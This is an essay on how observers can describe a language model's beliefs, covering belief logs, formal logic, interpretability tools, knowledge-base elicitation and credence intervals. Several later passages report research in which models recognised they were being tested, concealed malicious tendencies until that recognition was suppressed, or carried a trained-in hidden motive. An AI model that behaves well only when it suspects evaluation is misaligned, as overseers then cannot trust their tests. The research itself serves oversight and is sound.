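A person arguably believes many sentences that nobody has ever considered. One reason to count these as beliefs is that the person would accept them at once if asked. A critic could reply that a belief has to be stored somewhere. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) separates the explicit beliefs in an agent's store from the implicit beliefs that follow from them, and a list of the explicit ones could be finite. But a language model's weights don't contain a list of sentences. If a model outputs that a whale is heavier than a bicycle, it is unclear whether it had stored this or worked it out.

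A model can only read texts up to a certain length, so it can accept only finitely many sentences. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different strings of just ten tokens, and even if a model accepted only a tiny fraction of them, the list would be too long to print.

Chalmers suggests three ways to shorten the log. One is to include only active attitudes, the ones the system is using at that moment. The chess log would then include the judgement about the queen but not the belief that Paris is in France. That log would be enough to explain a particular move. It would be less useful to an evaluator who wants to know what a model would do with access to a bank account, because the relevant beliefs and goals might not become active until the model had that access.

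If the log instead listed the most significant attitudes, it could include standing beliefs too. Chalmers doesn't specify a scale of significance, and the right one would depend on the log's purpose. An employer checking for prejudice would rank a belief about an applicant's race near the top, even if that belief had changed the recommendation only slightly. Any cut-off would also exclude some beliefs that later turned out to matter.

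The remaining option is to search for all the attitudes that meet some criterion, such as being about Maria. A search leaves out whatever nobody thinks to look for. It may also produce an infinite list, because "Maria lives in Rome or pigs can fly" is about Maria, and endless other clauses could replace "pigs can fly." The searcher would also have to exclude anything that merely follows from another entry on the list.

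### Beliefs without sentences

Every entry in Lewis's format needs a sentence, but some attitudes may have no sentence that expresses them. Chalmers allows that a system could have attitudes to propositions that neither our language nor its own can express. A log would then need new notation, which might still capture them imperfectly. He also counts a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings as a generalised attitude. The map can be right or wrong about the world, but it isn't made of sentences. An observer could describe it with a series of sentences like "the nest is to the left of the food", or could simply draw it.

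Philosophers who have discussed the question mostly assume that we can say whatever we can think. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, quotes Michael Dummett's claim that language can communicate thoughts "without residue". Elliott finds the assumption reasonable but the arguments for it inconclusive. He has in mind an artificial language, whose sentences may be infinitely long and which perhaps no human could speak. So even if the assumption is true, some entries in a log of a model's beliefs could be unreadable.

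The Othello network shows a milder form of the problem. A log of black and white discs would have described the board correctly, but the network's activations more directly encoded which discs belonged to the player about to move. That distinction can be expressed in English, but a model might use others that English has no words for.

### A summary in place of a list

There are infinitely many beliefs of the form "p or q", but they all follow from p, so an observer could write down p and leave the reader to work out the rest. To describe everything the agent believes, the observer would also have to say that the agent has no beliefs beyond these. The computer scientist Hector Levesque showed how to express this in a formal language in *All I know* (1990).

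Suppose the only propositions in play are that it rains tomorrow and that a woman finds a clover. There are four ways for things to turn out, which logicians call *possible worlds*. In the standard theory, her beliefs correspond to the set of worlds that she considers possible, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. If we learn that she believes it will rain, three sets are compatible with this (ignoring the empty set, which represents contradictory beliefs):

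| Worlds she considers possible | Attitude to rain | Attitude to the clover |
|---|---|---|
| Rain with a clover, and rain without one | Believes | Leaves open |
| Rain with a clover | Believes | Believes |
| Rain without a clover | Believes | Disbelieves |

"She believes that it will rain" therefore doesn't settle her attitude to the clover. Aucher and Belle (2015) point out in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing on Planet Kripke* that an observer who can say only what an agent believes would have to list her non-beliefs as well.

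Levesque's new operator, O, picks out the first row. "She only believes that it will rain" means that the worlds she considers possible are exactly those in which it rains. Halpern and Lakemeyer, in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, split this into two claims: she believes *at least* that it will rain, because it rains in every world she considers possible, and *at most* that it will rain, because it stays dry in every world she rules out.

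This one statement determines everything she believes. Four worlds can form 16 different sets, so there are 16 claims about rain and clovers that differ in meaning. She believes only the four that are true in both of her worlds: that it will rain, that it will rain or she will find a clover, that it will rain or she won't find one, and the trivial claim that is true in every world. If we add more propositions, the statement also determines which of those she believes, since she believes only what it implies.

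Levesque wanted to model reasoning that depends on having no further information. For example, if all you know is that Tweety is a bird and that birds typically fly, you can conclude that Tweety flies, but not if you also know that Tweety is a penguin.

Even a perfectly logical agent's beliefs may have no finite summary if infinitely many of them are unrelated. When there is a finite summary, a reader still has to work out what follows from it. No general method can always do this once the summary's sentences can describe relations and use words like "every" and "some". A summary could therefore determine all of an agent's beliefs even though readers may be unable to find out whether a particular belief is among them.

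### Agents who miss consequences

A summary of this kind works only because the agent believes every consequence of what she believes. This follows from defining her beliefs by possible worlds. If one claim implies another, the second is true in every world where the first is true, so anyone who believes the first believes the second.

People often miss consequences of their beliefs, and models seem to as well. The edited version of GPT-J put the Eiffel Tower in Rome but didn't name it when the prompt was about a tower in Rome. A reader told only that the model believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would have expected it to name the tower.

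Some philosophers represent illogical agents by adding *impossible worlds*. In one of these, "it will rain" might be true while "it will rain or she will find a clover" is not. Elliott considers a very permissive version of the theory, in which every set of sentences has a world where exactly those sentences are true. This version can represent any combination of beliefs, however illogical. But for any two sentences, there is a world where the first is true and the second is not, so no belief follows from another. We can specify the agent's set of worlds only by listing every sentence she believes, so Elliott concludes that we might as well use the list.

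Describing the woman's beliefs takes many more questions if she doesn't believe all their consequences. If she does, she can be in one of 16 belief states about rain and clovers, one for each set of worlds. We can identify her state with four yes-or-no questions, each asking whether she considers a particular world possible. If she can instead believe any combination of the 16 claims, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, states, and we need 16 questions. With three propositions instead of two, we would need eight questions for the logical agent and 256 for the illogical one.

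Elliott makes the same complaint about degrees of belief. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in "rain and wind", 0.5 in "rain" and 0.2 in "snow". This breaks the rules of probability, because "rain and wind" can't be more likely than "rain". We can still represent it with four worlds:

| Sentences true in the world | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Rain and wind", "rain" and "snow" | 0.2 |
| "Rain and wind" and "rain" | 0.3 |
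| "Rain and wind" only | 0.2 |
| None | 0.3 |

For each sentence, adding up the table's numbers for the worlds in which it is true gives the number we started with, so the table is only a longer way to write the original three numbers.

Impossible worlds raise a further difficulty if we keep the usual assumption that anyone who has a credence in a proposition also has one in its complement, the set of all the other worlds. With so many impossible worlds, no sentence is true in exactly those other worlds, so at least half of a person's credences would be in things that nobody can express. Elliott would rather keep the ordinary possible worlds and accept that people's credences are more coherent than they look.

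An agent can also fall short of perfect logic in a systematic way. Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, gives each agent a level that limits how many times it can reason by cases. Suppose an agent explicitly believes that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and that Sally's father is rich. At level 0, it doesn't believe that Frank or Fred is rich. At level 1, it can consider each case and conclude that one of them is rich. To describe everything such an agent believes, we need only its explicit beliefs and its level. Schwering tested the system on Sudoku and Minesweeper and found that low levels were often enough for good results.

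Schwering doesn't discuss language models, and his agents miss consequences in an orderly way because he programmed them to. A language model might have a similar limit on how many steps it can take before it starts writing. But its lapses also depend on typos and word order, which have nothing to do with the number of steps. Until researchers can predict which consequences a model will miss, they can't replace the list with a summary, so they have to check its beliefs individually.

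### Lists of active concepts

Supervised probes can check a belief only if somebody has thought of the question first. Researchers have other methods that don't need one.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to turn an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to rebuild the original activation from that list. Researchers label each number by looking at which texts and pictures make it non-zero. This is how a 2024 study found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, the largest autoencoder in that study had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Someone could run it on every token and log the active units.

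Just under half of the autoencoder's units seemed to have an interpretation, though Claude itself interpreted them. One way to find omissions is to compare the units with a list from another source. For example, only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own units. Claude may well have had concepts of the others, and a larger autoencoder might have found them.

A complete list of units would still be mostly a list of concepts. As Chalmers points out, if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition wouldn't tell us whether the model believed it, wanted it or was just supposing it. Some units may also not stand for anything in the model's thinking. One was active when Claude was being sycophantic, but one can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery. Chalmers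 suggests combining autoencoders with the method propositional probes use to match names to properties, but he thinks much work remains.

The Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words such as "false", also produces a list without a question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculate, for each layer, how a small change in the activations at a token would affect the model's output there and at later tokens, then average the result over a thousand texts. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and keeps what an activation generally disposes the model to say. They apply this average to a new activation to score every token in the vocabulary, then read the highest-scoring words.

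In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, the top words included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model disposed to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick".

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the predicted next token. The basic version also misses any concept that has no single token of its own, although extensions exist for longer words and phrases. Even in the layers where the lens works well, it reads only part of the activations, and most of the features the model represents lie outside that part.

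The researchers could detect this gap by suppressing the part of the model that the lens reads. The model then struggled with more complex reasoning, but it still wrote fluently and drew many simple inferences, so those abilities must depend on something the lens doesn't read. An experiment like this shows that a log is incomplete and roughly what the missing part does, but not what it represents.

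For complex reasoning, the lens may come close to Chalmers's idea of logging only active attitudes. But its output is a list of words, and words like "secretly" and "trick" don't show who is tricking whom, or whether the model intends a trick or suspects one.

### Whole sentences

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also trained systems to take a model's activations as input and describe them in words. In principle, such a decoder could report "the user is lying about her age", whereas the lens would give only "lying" and "age". But a decoder trained to write plausible sentences may write one that the activations don't support. A researcher can test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the description changes too. To look for omissions, she can give the model a piece of information and see whether the decoder mentions it when asked an open question. She would have to repeat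 this for many kinds of information, since a decoder that reports names reliably might still leave out intentions.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An ordinary prompt is enough to produce this reasoning, which is already in sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. Chalmers says that in the best case it could serve as a kind of thought log, but he expects it to leave out important attitudes. It is also sometimes false. He cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which suggests that models often give wrong reasons for their answers. He doesn't estimate how much written reasoning leaves out, and the proportion probably varies with the model and the task.

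A researcher can catch some omissions by adding a detail to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. She can also compare the reasoning with the results of another instrument, such as the lens. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" with the lens, a sign that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When they removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had previously concealed. Someone reading only the model's output could have missed both the recognition and its effect.

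### Asking about everything

Researchers can also list a model's claims by questioning it on a very large scale. The method behind *GPTKB*, a series of databases, starts with one subject, such as the American engineer Vannevar Bush. A program asks the model for facts about him as *triples* of subject, relation and object, such as "Bush – born in – Everett". The model then picks out the objects that are named things, and the program asks about each in turn.

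The first run, on GPT-4o-mini, took 27 hours and cost $3,500. It collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects before reaching a limit the researchers had set. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues spent $14,000 to get 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. The newest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), does more to separate different things that share a name, and has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects.

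These lists are very long but not very accurate. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that the triples from GPT-4.1 were much less accurate than earlier benchmarks had suggested, and that inconsistency, ambiguity and hallucination were major problems. An inaccurate triple could still accurately record a false belief. But if the model would contradict the triple when asked again, the triple may not record a belief at all.

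A list of this kind is finished when the answers contain no new names. To see whether that happens, Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, restricted the questions to three topics: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the German share index DAX 40. All 30 runs with GPT-4.1-mini in English finished within a few hours. But the Babylon runs in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours, largely because the model kept producing slight variations on names it had already given. The Babylon runs with three other models were also unfinished after 96 hours. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples by then, most of them hallucinated, compared with about 12,000 in a typical finished run. Another model kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king, and the program treated each version as a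 new person.

Even the finished lists weren't complete, as Giordano and Razniewski found by repeating the same run ten times for each topic:

| Topic | Average number of named things | Exact overlap between two runs | Share with a close match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | 61% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | 69% |

The exact overlap is the number of names that appear in both runs, divided by the number that appear in either. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.33 means that they share about half their names. The lists differed between runs even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero.

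Ecologists use repeated samples like these to estimate how many fish they haven't caught. If a second catch contains only half of the fish marked in the first, each catch probably took about half of the fish in the lake. The same reasoning suggests that the model could name about 3,400 things connected with Babylon, twice as many as a typical run produces, though Giordano and Razniewski don't make this calculation. If we count close matches as the same thing, the estimate falls to about 2,900.

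Both figures are rough. The method assumes that every name is equally likely to appear, but the exact overlap was 0.51 for the best-known quarter of the names and only 0.22 for those with no entry in the Wikidata database. Such a difference usually makes the estimate too low. Hallucinated names raise it, because a name the model makes up in one run is unlikely to appear in the next.

Repeated runs also can't reveal anything that every run leaves out. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the original GPTKB paper, notes that better prompts might extract more, so the method gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. Using simple triples about named things avoids the endless "or" sentences, but triples can't naturally express a degree of confidence, a conditional plan or a suspicion that the user is lying.

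## What can a partial description support?

A list of a model's beliefs can be correct but incomplete, and an interval can be accurate even if a narrower one would be too. What an observer can conclude from such a description depends on how much it excludes and on the evidence for it.

### What all the functions share

A set of probability functions preserves links between a person's attitudes that separate intervals leave out, as in the example of the urn of coloured marbles. Rinard therefore extends the minimal interpretation to sets.

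Suppose an observer describes you with a set of functions whose values for LUCKY range from 0.0002 to 0.0006. Each function gives twice its value for LUCKY to the proposition that you will find a clover tomorrow or the day after. The set therefore shows that you are more confident of the two-day proposition. The intervals alone, [0.0002, 0.0006] and [0.0004, 0.0012], don't show this because they overlap.

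Rinard's first attempt at a definition counts a set of functions as accurate if everything about your state of mind that is true according to all of them is as true as possible of you. But, as on the supervaluationist reading, you have some exact credence in LUCKY according to every function, and the functions differ only in which number it is. Rinard wants to avoid the claim that you have an exact credence.

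Her solution is to remove some claims before checking the rest. She starts with the claims that are true according to every function. She then removes any claim that something exists, or any equivalent claim, if no particular instance of it is true according to every function. "There is a coin that you are more confident will land heads than you are of LUCKY" stays, because every function ranks a coin with bias 0.9 above the clover. She removes "There is some number that is your exact credence", because no particular number is your credence according to every function. The set is accurate if all the remaining claims are as true as possible of you. Removing a claim isn't the same as denying it, so the sets are as neutral about exact credences as the intervals are.

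The rule may need to remove more than Rinard mentions. For a coin with bias 0.0004, it is true according to every function that either you are more confident of heads than of LUCKY or you aren't, but the functions differ about which. If the rule kept such "either–or" claims for every coin, they would sort all the coins into two groups, which her principle forbids. She could use the same reasoning to remove an "either–or" claim whenever neither half is true according to every function.

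### Comparing, checking and learning

If the interval [0.95, 0.96] accurately describes your confidence in A and [0.97, 0.98] accurately describes your confidence in B, you are more confident of B than of A, even if you have no exact credence in either. Suppose a coin has a 0.965 chance of landing heads. You are more confident of B than of heads, and more confident of heads than of A.

Partial descriptions can also reveal incoherence. If [0.6, 0.7] is accurate for P and [0.5, 0.6] for "not P", no probability function fits both, because the two values would add up to at least 1.1 instead of 1. Establishing coherence takes more, because on Rinard's account it requires an accurate set whose functions all obey the rules of probability.

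She treats evidence similarly. E confirms H for you if some accurate set contains only functions that make H more probable on the supposition of E. Suppose a doctor's attitude to a patient's having a disease fits [0.2, 0.4], and she knows that a test is positive for 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, a positive result takes a function from *p* to

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

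This takes 0.2 to about 0.67 and 0.4 to about 0.84. Every value in between rises too, so the result confirms the disease. If the doctor updates rationally, [0.66, 0.85] will be accurate afterwards. (Rounding outwards keeps the interval safe.)

Rinard's general test for rational updating needs a small correction. It requires that any set that is accurate after you learn E can be obtained by taking a set that was accurate before and updating each of its functions on E. But an accurate set stays accurate when we add more functions, including ones that are unsure of E, and updating on E never produces such functions. The test works if we apply it only to sets whose functions are all certain of E. Rinard also allows that it may sometimes be unsettled whether E confirms H, because it may be unsettled whether the relevant sets are accurate.

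An interval for one proposition doesn't show how quickly someone would change her mind. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, her credence in heads on the next toss should be (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty should therefore both have a credence of 0.5. One more head takes the first to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. In the paper's terms, the *content* of a belief is the current prediction, and its *weight* is the number of new observations it is worth.

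The researchers measured both in nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. In one test, six of the models read either a record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of how many were heads and tails. The researchers chose cases in which a model's estimates after the record and after the summary agreed to within 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both. An ideal observer's estimate would move equally far in each case. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. In the sixth, it moved about equally far after each.

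The difference mostly disappeared when models wrote out the counts before answering. They then treated the 64 tosses as 58 to 67 observations in either form. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64. For a model that answers directly, though, an observer can't infer from its present estimate how it will respond to evidence, so she has to test it by giving it some.

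### Comparing a belief with coins

Rinard doesn't apply her coin comparisons to language models, but an observer could. Suppose the observer gives a model some facts about a railway line and wants to describe its attitude to the proposition that Maria's train will be late tomorrow. The numbers in this example are invented.

The observer first has to check that the model's confidence in heads is close to the coin's bias. Rinard assumes this for people because it is rational, but for a model it depends on what the observer measures. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B a probability of heads, the number of heads it predicted in the next 100 tosses changed accordingly, but the probability it gave to "heads" as the next token hardly changed. Raising the stated probability from 0.25 to 0.75 would have moved that token probability by only about 0.005, so an observer who used it to measure the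 model's confidence would get meaningless results.

So she tells the model each coin's bias and asks how many heads it expects in 100 tosses. Because her method relies on comparisons, she also asks it to compare the coins with other events of known probability. For example, it should rate heads on a coin with bias 0.4 as more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 7 of the 20 balls are red. If it fails these checks, its answers about the train may still show an order, but she can't attach numbers to them.

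She then asks which is more likely, heads or a late train, for coins with a range of biases. She allows only the answers A and B. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains one reason to restrict the answers. "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" describe the same event, so the probability of either text partly reflects how people phrase things. In half the questions A stands for the coin, and in the other half for the train, so that a preference for one letter cancels out. *BayesBench* (2026) swaps the letters for heads and tails in the same way. She uses ten wordings, starts a new conversation each time, and collects 200 answers for each coin:

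| Bias of the coin | Answers that favour the coin |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.30 | 47% |
| 0.35 | 71% |
| 0.40 | 96% |
| 0.45 | 99% |
| 0.50 | 100% |

Before looking at the results, she decided to call the model steady if at least 95% of its answers went the same way. It steadily favours the train up to a bias of 0.20, steadily favours the coin from 0.40, and is not steady in between. Taking the percentages at face value, she reports [0.20, 0.40]. She claims that the model is more confident of a late train than of heads on any coin with a bias below 0.20, and less confident of it than of heads on any coin with a bias above 0.40. She makes no claim about the coins in between.

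The 95% rule is arbitrary, and a 99% rule would have given [0.15, 0.45]. On the minimal interpretation, both intervals can be accurate.

### Why the interval might be wide

Part of the interval's width may come from asking too few questions. At a bias of 0.20, 4% of the answers favoured the coin, which just passes the test. But with 200 answers, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%, so a cautious observer would report [0.15, 0.45]. If 20,000 answers gave the same 4%, the range would be about 3.7% to 4.3%, and she could safely report [0.20, 0.40]. More data shrinks this *sampling error*, which is why *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for each probability five times and averages the answers. The answers should come from separate conversations, since answers that follow the same reasoning tend to be similar.

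More answers won't stop the model from wavering. They would give a more precise estimate of how often it favours the coin with bias 0.25, currently about 22% of the time, but that percentage needn't move towards 0 or 100.

Different instruments can also give different intervals. Suppose comparisons with coins give [0.20, 0.40] and a probe gives [0.35, 0.60]. If both intervals are accurate, so is their overlap, [0.35, 0.40], because the probe's lower limit and the coins' upper limit both hold. If the observer knows only that at least one is accurate, she should report the whole range, [0.20, 0.60]. If the probe had given [0.50, 0.60], the two intervals couldn't both be accurate descriptions of the same attitude.

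Taking more readings with both instruments would only make the observer more certain that they disagree. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Li and colleagues found that a record of 64 tosses strongly affected the probability of the next token but hardly affected the model's estimate. To narrow the range, she needs a different kind of evidence, such as a failed coin check or an intervention showing that the model doesn't use what the probe reads.

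The belief itself might also be indeterminate. If nothing about the model settles whether it is more confident of the train or of a coin with bias 0.3, no amount of data will narrow the interval enough to exclude 0.3. An observer can suspect indeterminacy when an interval remains after many answers and well-tested instruments, but the interval doesn't prove it. Someone who believes in exact credences could say that the model's credence is about 0.31, where its answers are evenly split, and that the variation in its answers is noise. Steady answers don't prove that the belief is exact either. With its randomness set to zero, a model might switch from train to coin at one exact bias, but at a different bias when the question is reworded.

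An observer can also narrow the interval by changing the model's state. If the model reasons about the timetable before answering, its answers may become steadier. The new interval would describe its attitude after reasoning, and the old one could still be accurate for its earlier attitude.

### What different claims need

People who write about a model's beliefs seldom report intervals. They usually make one of a few kinds of claim, which need different evidence:

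| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model represents P as true in this setting | A reading that works on known cases, tests against rival explanations, and an intervention |
| It is more confident of P than of Q | Readings of both with the same instrument, and a reason to think that the wording doesn't favour one |
| Its belief in P has changed | Readings before and after, and a check that the instrument still works after the change |
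| It has no belief that P | How often the method detects such a belief when there is one |
| These are all its relevant beliefs | How often the method detects every relevant kind of belief |

The qualification "in this setting" matters because a reading may depend on the wording, the persona and the conversation so far. Li and colleagues call the statement "The model believes p" "incomplete twice" because it does not specify which measurement it rests on or how much evidence the belief is worth.

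A comparison between P and Q is easier to support than a number, because it doesn't depend on the instrument's scale. Dies and colleagues found something similar when they used two methods to estimate the stability of beliefs. The methods' rankings agreed to some extent for every model and subject, but one method pushed the scores towards 1. They advise against comparing absolute scores from different methods. Even a ranking can mislead if the instrument treats P and Q differently, for example because only one of them contains a "not".

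A claim that a model's beliefs have changed is harder to support, because whatever changed the model may also have changed what the instrument detects. For example, probes trained before and after Open Character Training gave different results. Herrmann and Levinstein note that beliefs could change during training or within a conversation as the model learns something new, but they don't yet propose a standard for either case. One reasonable requirement is that a supposed new belief persist beyond the next question.

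Li and colleagues tested this by *steering*, or adding numbers to a model's activations. They took the average difference between the activations for records with 75% heads and those with 25% heads, and added it once while the model read a record. This changed the model's prediction as intended. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 24% in Qwen3 8B. When reading a real record had caused the change, 42% and 43% remained. The steered prediction stayed in place after a neutral passage of the same length, so the new evidence had undone it. In the larger Qwen3.8 27B, the change lasted about as well as one from a real record. Steering changed the prediction in all three models, but the changed prediction behaved like an ordinary belief only in Qwen3.8 27B.

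"It has no belief that P" could mean that the model disbelieves P, leaves it open or has no attitude to it at all. On any of these readings, how strongly finding nothing counts as evidence depends on how reliably the method detects beliefs that are there. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain belief, and her method never reports a belief that isn't there. If the method detects 90% of such beliefs, finding nothing should lower her estimate to about 9%. If it detects only 15%, her estimate should still be about 46%. To learn the detection rate, she has to test the method on models or texts where she already knows what there is to find.

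It is even harder to support the claim that a list includes all the relevant beliefs. If a method detects each of twenty beliefs 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it has only a 12% chance of finding all twenty. The observer also needs to know how well the method detects kinds of belief that nobody thought to test. She could instead make the narrower claim that her method found no other beliefs about applicants' race and that it detected 90% of the ones she planted.

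### Two claims about Claude

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic reported cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model being studied. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards texts that lead to good reconstructions. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

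Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the texts showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The rate was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check these readings against Claude's actual beliefs, which nobody can observe. They instead tested whether the readings changed as expected, and found that rewriting a test to be more realistic lowered the rate.

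This is good evidence that something in Claude's activations differs between tests and ordinary use. The method describes it as a suspicion of being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this doesn't make it a belief, because a state that represented an artificial prompt or the usual format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. They also point out that a text can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

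Šekrst and Geld's objection applies even to experiments that changed Claude's behaviour. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, replacing the claim that even numbers would be rewarded with the claim that they would be penalised. They then steered Claude with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two descriptions, and its answers changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the answers, but that state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency to give certain answers.

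As in the experiments on probes, a more direct test would distinguish a belief about being tested from a representation of artificiality. Researchers could add a credible notice that the task is a test to an otherwise realistic prompt, and could also find real requests that happen to look artificial. The belief should depend on the notice, and the representation of artificiality on how the prompt looks. Without such a test, "Claude represented something about the test-like nature of these tasks" is less specific than "Claude believed that it was being tested" but better supported.

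Anthropic's researchers already give up some detail for reliability when they read the descriptions. These sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the original text never mentions, though the text does concern his dynasty. The researchers read them for general themes and look for independent evidence. "Something about this dynasty" is more likely to be right than the king's name, just as "forty-something" was for the television channel.

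The rate of 26% also doesn't show that Claude had no suspicion on the other 74% of problems, because each autoencoder reads only one layer, and reading every token of a long transcript would take too much compute. In another experiment, auditors looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They found it 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it. These figures measure the success of whole investigations, so they aren't a detection rate for beliefs about being tested. But they show that the method can help considerably and still usually miss a hidden motive.

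*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the kind of check that a negative claim needs. In one test, Qwen3 8B reads English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The researchers compare what the model infers about a writer's native language from the essay with what it infers from descriptions of its own activations. Because they know the right answers, they can count what the descriptions miss. Even after a good result, the test would need repeating for suspicions and motives, which may be harder to detect than native language.

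Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports Anthropic's finding that internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during that model's training. These representations were active when researchers tried to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. This supports the claim that the model represented something suspicious about those scenarios and that the representation affected its behaviour. "Knows" in the headline is a stronger claim, since a model could respond to suspicious content without thinking that somebody is testing it.

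### Are such descriptions too weak to use?

One objection is that accuracy is too easy to achieve. The interval [0, 1] is accurate for every attitude anyone could have, because no credence lies outside it, so an observer who always reported it would never be wrong but would convey no information. The interval for the train, [0.15, 0.45], is different because the experiment could have refuted it. If the model had regularly rated a late train as more likely than heads on a coin with bias 0.45, the interval would have been wrong.

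How much an interval has to exclude depends on the question. If the model's probability that the train will be late is somewhere in [0.15, 0.45], then the model thinks the train will probably be on time. But the interval doesn't settle whether that probability is above one in three.

Many decisions depend only on which side of a threshold a probability is on, so predicting them doesn't require an exact number. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* uses choices between a certain payoff of 100 and a payoff of 100/*p*\* if an event happens, where *p*\* is the threshold. If *p*\* is 0.25, the model chooses between 100 points for certain and 400 points if the train is late. If the model tries to maximise its expected points and its probability that the train is late is between 0.30 and 0.40, an observer can predict that it will gamble, because the gamble is worth at least 120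 points on average. A narrower accurate interval would give the same prediction.

The interval [0.20, 0.40] doesn't settle the choice between the gamble and a certain 100 points, since the gamble could be worth anything from 80 to 160. Adding a rule, such as choosing the option with the highest minimum value, would make the choice depend on how much the observer happened to report. [0.20, 0.40] and [0.30, 0.40] can both be accurate for the same model, but the rule would select the certain 100 points on the wider interval and the gamble on the narrower one. If Rinard is right, there may be no narrowest interval to use instead. The observer should first find out whether asking more questions would move the lower limit above 0.25.

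Some tasks need a single number. An insurer who covers late trains and wants to use the model's opinion has to set a price, and may base it on 0.3 because that is near the middle of the interval. This can be sensible, but it doesn't make 0.3 the model's credence. She should also record the interval, because the next person to use the number may have a decision that depends on whether the credence is above 0.25.
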